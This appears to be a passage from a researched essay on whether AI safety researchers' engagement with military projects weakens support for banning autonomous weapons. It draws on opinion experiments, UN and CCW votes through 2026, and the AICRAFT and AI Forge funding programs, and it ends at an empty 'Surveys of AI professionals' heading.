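Voluntary action does not always reduce support for binding rules. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) examined how companies' adoption of contested practices, such as cage-free eggs or sustainable forestry, affects support for laws requiring them. Adoption might reduce support by suggesting that the companies have the problem under control, or increase it by drawing attention to a problem people hadn't noticed. In two studies, announced changes could increase support for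 legislation, although the effect varied with people's politics.

It is not obvious why these results differ from the others. The reason may be that most people already know about climate change, so a voluntary measure can only reassure them, while few have thought about how hens live until a company changes its practice. If that is right, a Pentagon announcement about ethical AI might alarm people who had never heard of autonomous weapons and reassure legislators who had. Another possibility is that a law looks cheaper and more feasible once a company has changed its practice. A concession can also show activists what they have failed to get, as when landmine campaigners pressed harder for a ban after states agreed to weaker rules in 1996.

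Public support for a voluntary scheme also depends on its design. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, asked 1,941 Swiss citizens to choose between pairs of proposals that combined voluntary action by companies with government oversight. The proposals concerned pesticides and the carbon footprint of finance. People were more supportive of schemes that were transparent, included monitoring, and would trigger new legislation if voluntary action failed. The Pentagon's AI guidelines had few of these features, so they may have reassured the public less than an environmental program that had them would.

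Respondents also preferred schemes that gave groups outside government a part in the decisions, but they held parliament somewhat less responsible for the results when such groups took part. Of the findings from these experiments, this one is probably the most relevant to the worry about safety researchers on military advisory boards. If the same thing happens with weapons, inviting respected outsiders would make a program more popular and also spread the blame if it went wrong. However, pesticides are very different from targeting software, and the outside groups in the Swiss proposals were not individual experts with reputations for caution.

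People's views about business and government may also affect whether they treat a voluntary measure as a substitute for a law. *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?* (Kolcava and Bernauer, 2021) surveyed 1,677 people in another Swiss study and found that those who thought the two sides usually cooperate supported self-regulation more. Those who thought one side obstructs the other preferred to rely on either companies or the government. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot show that these views caused the preferences. But it suggests that some people don't think they have to choose between voluntary action and regulation, and a safety researcher's work with the military might do little to turn those people against a ban.

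### Evidence about AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the involvement of safety researchers makes people more favorable to military AI or less favorable to a ban. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same autonomous weapon to three groups. They could tell the first group nothing about safeguards, the second that the weapon has them, and the third that a well-known safety researcher helped design them. They could then ask everyone whether they support funding the weapon and whether they support banning it.

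Researchers could adapt the experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) to test whether voluntary safeguards reduce support for binding rules. In it, AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company whose largest model they had come to believe was conscious. What they learned about safeguards varied, and they reported how much they supported the project. Views about conscious machines are a poor guide to views about weapons, but including AI researchers would be useful because their willingness to join military projects is part of the dispute.

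The best recent evidence on what the public wants comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. After reading about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, respondents compared pairs of hypothetical regulations for these uses. The regulations differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

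Across all three uses, respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. For warfare, they also preferred government control to self-regulation by companies, and they favored international rules more strongly than for the other two uses. People in the two leading AI powers were less keen on international rules in general. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

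Voluntary promises from companies are less likely to satisfy people who want governments in charge, which may help campaigners. But governments also use military AI, so a respondent who chose "government" might be satisfied with the Pentagon's own review process. Someone who chose "safety" could likewise be content with a safer weapon. Respondents rated even the less popular options favorably on average, so many people might accept a weak rule if their government offered one. The experiment did not test whether offering a weak rule would reduce their interest in a stronger one.

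*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used US survey data from 2023 to test the hypothesis that people who trust AI companies want less regulation. Once the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was, trust in companies no longer had a significant association with support for stronger rules. This suggests that trust affects support for regulation mainly by changing how risky AI seems. If so, a safety researcher who joins a weapons program would weaken support for a ban mainly by making the weapons seem less dangerous. But these findings are correlations, and people who already think AI is safe may trust AI companies for that reason.

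*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined conduct instead of opinion. Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, and the study scored 16 companies on 30 indicators each, using information public by the end of 2024. It warns that such commitments can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Joint commitments by so many companies resemble the industry-wide programs that had the strongest effect in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. The scores cannot show whether the commitments reduced voters' or legislators' interest in a law, but they can help both groups notice empty promises.

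### Differences between pollution and weapons

People who favor a carbon tax have to accept a visible cost, and a nudge lets them feel they have acted without paying it. Similarly, legislators who believe that rival countries would ignore a ban on autonomous weapons would see the ban as a military disadvantage, whereas ethical guidelines require very little. So they are probably also tempted to settle for the weaker measure. The temptation might even be stronger, since losing a war is worse than paying more for electricity. The experiments give only mixed support for this reasoning, however. Describing the carbon tax as more costly made it less popular but did not make the nudge reduce support for it by a larger amount.

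Secrecy is a bigger difference. In the pre-emption model, campaigners know what the safeguards are worth. Outsiders can in principle measure a factory's emissions, but they usually cannot inspect a classified targeting system. They must rely on whoever vouches for it, which gives a trusted researcher's word more weight than it would have in a pollution dispute. The Swiss results suggest that secrecy could also have the opposite effect, because people were less supportive of schemes they could not monitor. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the audience already trusts the military.

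Weapons also have no consumer market, so campaigners cannot organize the kind of boycott that helped activists in Egorov and Harstad's model when the government was passive. A specialist arms maker therefore faces less public pressure to offer concessions. A company that sells a chatbot to the public and a version of it to the military is more exposed, because its customers and employees can leave.

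Finally, the government both buys and regulates weapons. In the environmental case, a company adopts safeguards to keep the government from acting, whereas a defense ministry may adopt them to keep legislators or other states from restricting the ministry itself. Campaigners have to persuade a government to bind its own forces, and for a treaty they have to persuade many governments. If this raised the cost of the campaign in the earlier example from $40 million to $80 million, safeguards worth $20 million would be enough to stop it. If the cost rose above $100 million, the campaign would not happen even without safeguards.

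The model therefore predicts weak safeguards for weapons, or none. A military that adopts safeguards anyway may have a different motive. Commanders want reliable weapons, partly to avoid hitting their own troops. A safety researcher who works on reliability may be improving safeguards that the military would have adopted without any threat of a ban. Those safeguards could still reduce support for a ban, even if nobody adopted them for that purpose.

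The experiments also measure the effect of a safeguard, not the effect of having a researcher's name on it. Suppose ethical guidelines for autonomous weapons reduced support for a ban by 10 points, and would have reduced it by 8 points without any respected researcher's name on them. The researchers would be responsible for 2 points, or more if the guidelines would not have existed without them. Critics who attribute the full effect to the researchers assume that the military could not have produced credible guidelines alone.

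The experiment that restored support for the carbon tax suggests that researchers who work on a safeguard could reduce their share of the crowding out by stating plainly that it solves only a small part of the problem and does not replace a ban. In the experiment, a short explanation removed the crowding out without making the nudge unpopular. This gives some reason to think the physicist David Mermin was too pessimistic when he thought no disclaimer could cancel the endorsement implied by applying for missile-defense money. But participants read the explanation just before they decided. A researcher's disclaimer would have to reach legislators at a similar moment, and the officials presenting the program to them would have little reason to mention it.

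## Whether engagement has slowed the campaign to ban autonomous weapons

The crowding-out experiments lasted minutes, while diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. If milder measures have weakened support for a ban, we would expect some states to have lost interest in a treaty after endorsing voluntary principles, or to have cited experts' work on safer weapons when they refused to negotiate. There is little evidence that either happened and considerable evidence of other obstacles to a treaty.

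### The campaign and the UN votes

Human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and researchers gave it credibility early on. Noel Sharkey, Arkin's critic, was one of its best-known spokespeople. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. The signers compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and said they did not want others to "tarnish their field".

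Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this rule in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, though it is not binding. The table gives the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and the latest from Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

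| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The full Assembly confirmed the first three resolutions. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that yes votes rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024. The record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists 164 votes in favor, 6 against and 7 abstentions.

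Support looks flat, but the resolutions became more demanding. The first mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The October 2026 resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The campaign kept the same majority for a bigger request, which is a modest success. But an "instrument" can be voluntary, so a yes vote does not amount to support for a ban. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

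### The November 2026 review conference

In 2023 the convention's parties asked an expert group to draft possible elements of an agreement, and work on the text began in 2024. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 states shared that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft treaty protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) notes that their proposal left any prohibitions for the negotiators to decide.

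The convention's parties met in Geneva on November 16 to decide. Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's speaking rights, so the talks were informal all week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the mandate's wording changed over the last two days. A majority had initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft changed the protocol's main purpose to "specify" and "codify" existing law. At about two on Saturday morning the text no longer promised a protocol, but it still mentioned negotiation and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both references, which were removed by half past three.

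States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterward whether it would be binding. Løvold works with Lex International, which wants a treaty, but *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports the same account of Russia's demands from a former International Atomic Energy Agency official.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said that a protocol "at least" remained possible. It does, but the United States and Russia can each veto one in 2028.

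The five countries that matter most to the talks do not hold the same position:

| Country | Position | Voted against the October 2026 resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary guidelines | Yes |
| Russia | Says existing law already covers these weapons | Yes |
| Israel | Opposes binding rules | Yes |
| India | Has called a binding treaty premature | No |
| China | Has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, defined very narrowly | No |

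India's position is the hardest to infer from its votes. It opposed the 2023 resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026. Yet Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), an Austrian news article published just before the conference, still listed India with the United States, Russia and Israel as blocking binding rules.

### Voluntary principles as a rival to the treaty

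In February 2023 the United States announced a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems properly, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapon and has no means of enforcement. More than 50 states endorsed it, but Russia, China and India did not.

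The Americans made the announcement in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands organized with South Korea. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed that summit's call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a somewhat more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles, and the United States and China both declined. The Dutch defense minister described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments wanted responsible limits but feared that adversaries would not accept them.

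Campaigners objected in 2023 that the American declaration fell far short of the binding rules they wanted. American officials replied that the declaration covered military AI in general, much of which has nothing to do with autonomous weapons, and that it complemented the Geneva talks. Campaigners took a similar view of weak outcomes in Geneva, and before the 2026 conference Stop Killer Robots said that a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol would be "a meaningless waste of resources", according to Løvold.

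The conduct of other governments mostly supports the officials' view. Austria sponsored the General Assembly resolutions and was one of the seven states that proposed immediate negotiations. It also endorsed the American declaration and led its working group on human oversight. The Netherlands, which started the REAIM summits, chaired the expert group that drafted elements for a treaty. Neither government seems to have treated voluntary principles as a substitute for law.

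These governments may be unusually committed, however. Crowding out is more likely among states that care little about the issue and want to be seen doing something. It would be evident if states that had supported a binding treaty stopped doing so after endorsing the declaration, while similar states that never endorsed the declaration kept supporting one. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

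The American record is more suggestive. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and against them in 2025 and 2026. It also reversed its vote on a separate resolution about military AI that provided only for three days of discussion. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said this risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance. Yet in Geneva, where a treaty was a real possibility, the United States favored voluntary norms.

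This roughly matches the economic model of pre-emption, which predicts that a government will offer voluntary safeguards only where it faces a threat of something stricter. We would expect the same from an administration that dislikes all international rules but dislikes voluntary ones least.

### Explaining the lack of a treaty

The CCW's consensus rule, the most popular explanation among campaigners for the slow progress, makes a treaty difficult mainly when an important state does not want one. The CCW has adopted binding rules by consensus before, most recently a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war. If the rule were the main obstacle, states should be able to agree on a treaty soon after moving the talks elsewhere. States negotiated the treaties on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, and the General Assembly can start treaty talks by majority vote, as it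 did for nuclear weapons in 2016. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have had these options all along but have so far stayed in Geneva, presumably because they want the main military powers to take part.

The opposition of major military powers is therefore a better explanation, and the evidence for it is unusually direct because observers can see which delegations objected to which words. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise says that Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing such weapons. A treaty that failed despite the powers' support would count against this explanation, as would one that failed outside the CCW for lack of other signatories, but neither has happened.

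Wartime demand for drones could explain that opposition. Deen quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Jamming also gives armies a reason to add autonomy, because a drone that can find its own target doesn't need a radio link to a pilot. Changes in states' positions after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, especially among the states that felt most threatened, would help separate the war's effect from older motives. But the United States was already arguing against a ban in its 2018 paper, and Russia was resisting one then too. The war probably hardened existing positions and made a treaty more urgent for everyone else. The link between demand for drones and opposition to a ban is also weaker than it looks, because people still pilot most of the drones in use. According to ABC News, activists say drones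 that can strike independently have appeared only in some instances.

The effect of disagreement over definitions is easier to test. If it was what kept states from negotiating, an agreed definition should have helped. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons on September 5, 2026. Eleven weeks later, however, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

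The test is imperfect. Løvold describes the September report as heavily watered down, and states may have agreed on it partly because it settled so little. Definitions could still matter a great deal once drafting begins. In 2018, for instance, China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that can evolve beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would barely restrict China. A state can also argue about definitions to delay a treaty it opposes for other reasons.

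The remaining explanation is that experts reframed the issue, leading governments to ask how to use autonomous weapons responsibly instead of whether to allow them. Only this explanation would make safety researchers partly responsible. Evidence that officials relied on experts' work when they rejected a treaty, or changed their minds after experts advised them, would support it over the others.

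The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence comes closest to a case where engagement slowed the campaign. Its 2021 final report opposed a global ban, arguing that properly tested weapons could comply with the laws of war and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. The commission's technical members gave this advice more authority. But American diplomats had taken the same position three years earlier, in a paper that cited no research on machine ethics, so the commission was supporting existing policy. Later American votes also fit poorly with the idea that ethical language made refusing a treaty respectable. If it had, the government should have kept using that language, but American opposition hardened in 2025, the same year the Pentagon's innovation office removed its responsible-AI guidelines from its website.

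The public does not seem to have accepted the reframing either. In an October 2026 survey that the Future of Life Institute ran with the polling company Dynata, 94 percent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. The institute campaigns for a treaty, and people who only want safer weapons could also support "control". Still, the result suggests that the public has not lost interest in binding rules.

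Reframing may have had more influence on the treaty's content. The campaign first asked for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Most of its allies now want states to ban some, such as those that target people, and regulate the rest. The president of the 2026 conference described the next two years' work in much the same way in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Technical experts helped show that autonomy comes in degrees, which makes a single ban harder to write. Campaigners also had a diplomatic reason to compromise, since more states will accept limits on a weapon than will give it up.

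### How much American experts could have changed

Russia is the main reason to think that engagement by safety researchers had little effect on the outcome in Geneva. The researchers in this debate mostly work with the American military or its suppliers and have no obvious influence in Moscow. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said in November that the delegation had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

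Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that Russia would have blocked a treaty mandate whatever the United States did. Removing expert advice would then have raised the chance of a mandate by at most 10 percentage points, even if that advice were the only reason for American opposition and no other country would have objected. The effect would be much smaller if the Pentagon had its own reasons to oppose a treaty, as it surely did.

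This calculation applies only to a forum where Russia has a veto. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would have been much more valuable with American support, and experts who helped keep that support away could have done more harm than the Geneva record suggests. Løvold thinks serious supporters must now look outside the CCW, while Deen's source expects them to wait and see what happens over the next two years. If they leave, countries such as Britain and South Korea, which have strong AI industries and close ties to the American military, will have to decide whether to join. Those countries' experts might have real influence on that choice.

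### Researchers who campaign and researchers who engage

Researchers have also given the campaign a lot of credibility, although critics of engagement usually discuss the credibility that researchers give the military. After the 2026 conference, news reports quoted Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, alongside professional campaigners. Tegmark said states had settled for just talking "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

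The 2015 letter, with its thousands of signatures, attracted a great deal of publicity but did not persuade the United States or Russia to negotiate. That makes it harder to believe that a much smaller number of researchers on military projects were the deciding influence against negotiations. The comparison is not quite fair, because an adviser whom officials already trust may influence them more than a thousand outsiders.

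Researchers who work with a military may stop campaigning even if nobody asks them to, though some clearly did not. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent advocate of a ban, appeared in *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny assassin drones that campaigners showed in Geneva in 2017. Around the same time, his research group had DARPA funding for work on probabilistic programming. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who helped organize the 2015 letter, had earlier received US Air Force money to study subjects such as voting systems. This was basic research, so their cases are weak evidence about researchers who join a targeting project or depend on the Pentagon for their careers.

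Other signatories later did work that seemed at odds with the letter. Eric Horvitz, then the head of Microsoft's main research laboratory, signed it in 2015 and later served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended against a ban. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which said that companies and governments should work together to support national security. This doesn't prove that either man changed his mind. A commission's report is a compromise among its members, and a company can sell to the military while the head of its AI laboratory would still welcome a treaty. Both men also worked for companies that stood to profit from government contracts, which could explain their conduct without any influence from the military.

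Arkin does not fit the worry at all, because he had not campaigned for a ban before he took Army money.

A better test would follow everyone who signed the 2015 letter and compare those who later took defense money or joined a military supplier with those who did not. If engagement silences people, the first group should have been less likely to sign later appeals, such as the 2018 pledge not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. But researchers with doubts about a ban might also be more willing to take the money, so the comparison would have to account for what they had said before they took it.

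## Making military work ordinary within AI safety research

Tracking the people who signed the 2015 letter would show whether military work silences researchers who have already taken a public position, but most researchers never take one. They learn what is acceptable largely from what their colleagues do, so a field's attitude to military work can change even if no one is persuaded by argument.

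Military work usually becomes normal in a profession through small steps, without anyone having to decide that military AI is good. A military funding call appears where people already look for grants, and a few colleagues apply. Fewer people comment on the next call, and anyone who still objects begins to look eccentric. If the money later pays for students and computing power, researchers who refuse it fall behind those who accept.

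The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much this kind of process can depend on a few people. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and each will take military money only after a certain number of others have. The first will take it before anyone else does, the second needs one other person to have accepted, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. Once the first researcher accepts, all the others follow. But if the second researcher needed two others instead of one, the process would stop after one person, even though a survey would find almost no difference between the two fields. Real researchers also have their own opinions about war, and a large enough grant can persuade someone to accept before others do. Still, the model explains why critics might worry about a very small program.

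Military work is probably further from being ordinary in AI safety than in the rest of AI, because much safety research has depended on funding from philanthropists and AI companies instead of the Pentagon.

### The AICRAFT dispute

In early 2026 the technology company AE Studio advertised AICRAFT, a project funded by DARPA, on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. The project concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. AE Studio would choose six researchers and lend each of them a team of engineers for two weeks to test an idea that might otherwise go untested. Each researcher would contribute about four hours and receive a $1,000 stipend. AE Studio would then recommend the most promising pilots to DARPA for a possible three-month extension.

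Together, the six researchers would spend about 24 hours on the project and receive $6,000 in stipends. AE Studio called AICRAFT the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community, and said it hoped that success would justify much larger government spending. The claim to be first is true only in a narrow sense, because DARPA had already funded Stuart Russell's group, though not for alignment research.

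One strongly anti-war commenter objected that no AI safety forum should welcome such a call. They argued that militaries want AI that is dangerous by design, so aligning a system with a military's wishes does not make it safe. They compared the announcement to an oil company recruiting for greener drilling at an environmental conference, and found it especially troubling while the United States was using force in Iran and Venezuela.

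The comparison is useful because it separates doing the work from hosting recruitment for it. An environmental conference could tolerate a member who advises an oil company and still refuse to host the company's recruiters, because hosting them suggests to everyone else that the job is normal. But LessWrong's readers could criticize AICRAFT's terms only because AE Studio had posted them there. If a forum turned such calls away, the recruiting might just move to private emails.

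Defenders of the project replied that AICRAFT fell under budget category 6.1, which the Pentagon uses for basic research. They likened it to a National Science Foundation grant and said that an objection to AICRAFT would apply to all basic alignment research. They also made a version of the replaceability argument, that if alignment researchers stay away, the military's systems will just be less well aligned. One defender accused the objector of caring more about "clean hands" than about consequences.

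The two replies are in some tension. If the research is too basic to have military uses, refusing to do it can't make military systems much worse. If it would make those systems noticeably better, the objector has a reason to care who uses them. A defender could consistently answer that basic research improves all AI in the long run, including the military's, but then the harm from one researcher's refusal would be small and distant.

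The comparison with the NSF also misses part of the complaint about legitimization, which is that it matters who funds the research. An NSF grant for the same experiment would produce the same knowledge, but it would not bring the Pentagon's research agency into a safety forum as a sponsor.

The discussion showed some signs of normalization. The objector conceded that most of the forum might disagree. Other commenters asked questions that people ask about any grant, including how AE Studio would judge proposals, who would own the results, and what hurdles researchers would face before publishing them. But people who dislike a grant can ignore it without commenting, so a handful of comments is poor evidence of what the forum's users thought. The defenders also felt the need to answer the objection at length, which suggests that military funding was still open to question.

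### AI Forge

On June 1, 2026, DARPA, the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a federal office that works with AI companies on testing their models) launched a much larger program called AI Forge. The call for it also appeared on LessWrong. AI Forge pays universities to study how to understand AI systems, control them and protect them from attack, which are central subjects in AI safety. DARPA justifies the program partly by saying that AI is becoming part of "warfighting functions", which creates problems that commercial research neglects.

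In January, eight leading AI companies had met chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on what those problems were. They produced a list of 15 research challenges, which DARPA plans to revisit every six months. The program's manager invited proposals for projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide from the company that runs the program's website.

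By August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions. The government sponsors included the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and Special Operations Command. The universities included MIT, Cornell and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, which had all been at the center of the 1985 dispute over missile-defense research.

The list is weak evidence of what researchers think, although it looks like approval from most of the country's leading universities. Each university could send only one response, which a senior administrator had to authorize. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, for instance, asked people on campus to describe relevant work and did not allow faculty members to respond individually. A professor there who objected could decline to contribute but could not take the university's name off the response. Responding also committed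 a university to very little, so some may have responded only to keep open the chance of a grant.

DARPA nevertheless said the nearly 130 responses validated an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. In 1985, the office that recruited academics for missile defense had used its 3,000 inquiries in a similar way.

Researchers do not seem to have boycotted AI Forge on the scale of the 1985 pledge. This could be a sign that military funding has become ordinary, but AI Forge also gives opponents of weapons less reason to stay away. The pledge's signers objected to the missile shield itself, whereas a researcher can oppose autonomous weapons and still want to know why AI systems fail.

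DARPA's invitation to AI companies offers them a way to "expand national security credibility". The critics of missile defense worried that officials wanted to benefit from universities' prestige, but here a military agency is offering companies the benefit of its own. If companies find the offer attractive, working with the Pentagon must already improve their standing with some of the audiences they care about. But the phrase is promotional, and it may mean little more than a reputation for handling sensitive work well.

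The NSF's part in AI Forge could do more to normalize military funding than the Pentagon's. Scientists who avoid defense money have often relied on the NSF, a civilian agency. The NSF announced AI Forge in almost the same words as DARPA, so a researcher who applies can truthfully call it an NSF program. DARPA also hopes the program will help "steer the broader AI community" toward work that national security needs, which would affect people who never apply.

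There is a good case for taking part, because AI Forge asks grantees to release their results under permissive open-source licenses. A hospital could use a better method of diagnosing AI errors as freely as the Army could. But only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and foreign nationals need approval before they can take part in the later stages of an application. A laboratory that came to depend on such grants might find it harder to give foreign researchers leading roles.

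So far, most researchers lose nothing by refusing AI Forge, because a university may submit only one proposal per round and few of its researchers could win a grant even if they all wanted one. They would give up more if the program grew, because it also offers access to leading models and to computing power that few universities can afford. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* reported in August that the first round had closed, but the site did not yet list any active projects.

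### The shelter of basic research

Both programs describe their work as basic or fundamental. DARPA (2026) used the phrase "fundamental AI research" in its request to universities, and AICRAFT's defenders relied on the same idea. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) argues that this label gives scientists "shelter from significant moral questions" by making their work seem unconnected to war.

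Widder, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and their colleagues started with 46,175 federal funding calls and narrowed these to 7,187 documents the Pentagon issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They used software to search the documents and group successive versions of the same call, then read a selection closely.

Their best evidence is that calls for basic research often mention military uses. A 2024 faculty fellowship invited "blue sky" research without specific applications in mind, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. It also aimed to train students "for the defense workforce". An Army call to historically Black colleges noted that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery. Another basic research program was about the "Internet of Battlefield Things".

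Applicants for Pentagon funding have a reason to explain how their work would help the military. Widder and colleagues think this teaches researchers to see problems as the Pentagon does. If so, writing a proposal can make military work seem normal to a researcher even without any influence from colleagues.

A university's definitions can also let researchers do military work without calling it weapons research. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, and its computer scientists distinguish weapons research from other military research. They counted Crusher, an autonomous vehicle for battlefield use, as "non-weapons" research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

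Researchers also influence the Pentagon. In some grant calls from 2017 and 2018, the Pentagon criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and in several it prohibited applicants from using it. By 2021, it predicted in one call that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. The Pentagon had adopted academics' enthusiasm, though it sometimes admitted that the old problems remained. Widder and colleagues call this relationship "mutual enlistment".

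The study is more convincing about the calls than about the scientists. It did not include interviews, so its account of how the label affects scientists' consciences is an interpretation. Some applicants may write a paragraph about soldiers to satisfy a reviewer and never think of it again. The researchers also call their selection of examples indicative, so it doesn't show how common such language is.

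The label can also mark a real moral difference. Someone who proves a theorem about learning has much less control over how an army uses it than someone who designs a targeting system, and it seems fair to hold the theorist less responsible. But the difference matters little for normalization, because either kind of grant makes the Pentagon a familiar sponsor.

According to the study's acknowledgments, military funding partly supports Gururaja's research, although not this study. This suggests that such funding is hard to avoid at a university like Carnegie Mellon. It also shows that accepting the money doesn't always stop a researcher from criticizing its source.

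### The implicated scientist

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, build on this study to argue that AI researchers share in the harm done by AI weapons even if they never work on one. They borrow Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject" for someone who contributes to a harmful system or benefits from it, but neither controls it nor directly hurts anyone. They think AI researchers fit this description because the field developed with military money and gives them salaries, grants and status. Their aim is to find out what researchers could change, rather than to make them feel guilty.

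According to the normalization argument, even basic research with military funding brings universities and the military closer together. The relationship comes to seem normal, and people and knowledge then move more easily between them. A researcher who takes the money for harmless work might therefore make it easier for a colleague to take money for a weapon.

This is plausible, but Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia don't test it, and their evidence about basic research comes mainly from Widder and colleagues. Implication is also too broad an idea to apply easily to a particular grant. If nearly everyone in AI is implicated, a researcher who turns down AICRAFT is still implicated. The argument about normalization is more useful for that decision because, if it is right, a researcher who refuses avoids helping to make military work normal.

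Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia advise researchers to avoid military money when they can, and suggest civilian government grants, philanthropic foundations and crowdfunding instead. AI Forge complicates the advice about government grants, because a civilian agency is one of its founders. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia suggest that researchers who cannot avoid military funding look critically at how their work serves military aims and find ways to "sabotage" those aims collectively. Many scientists who share the pair's worries would object to sabotage, because taking a sponsor's money while planning to frustrate the sponsor is hard to reconcile with honesty.

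They recognize that refusing is harder for some people than for others. A tenured professor may have a say in which grants a department pursues, while a doctoral student usually depends on a supervisor's funding, and an international student who protests may face additional risks. Refusing may also be getting harder. Canada, where both of them work, plans to increase defense-related research and development by 85 percent. If the people with the most to lose give in first, a department could look comfortable with military work even though many of its junior members are not.

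They presented the paper as a talk at AI for Peace, a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. So criticism of military work still had a place at the center of the field in 2026. But a separate workshop can also sideline a concern, and the researchers most comfortable with military funding were probably the least likely to attend.

### Surveys of AI professionals

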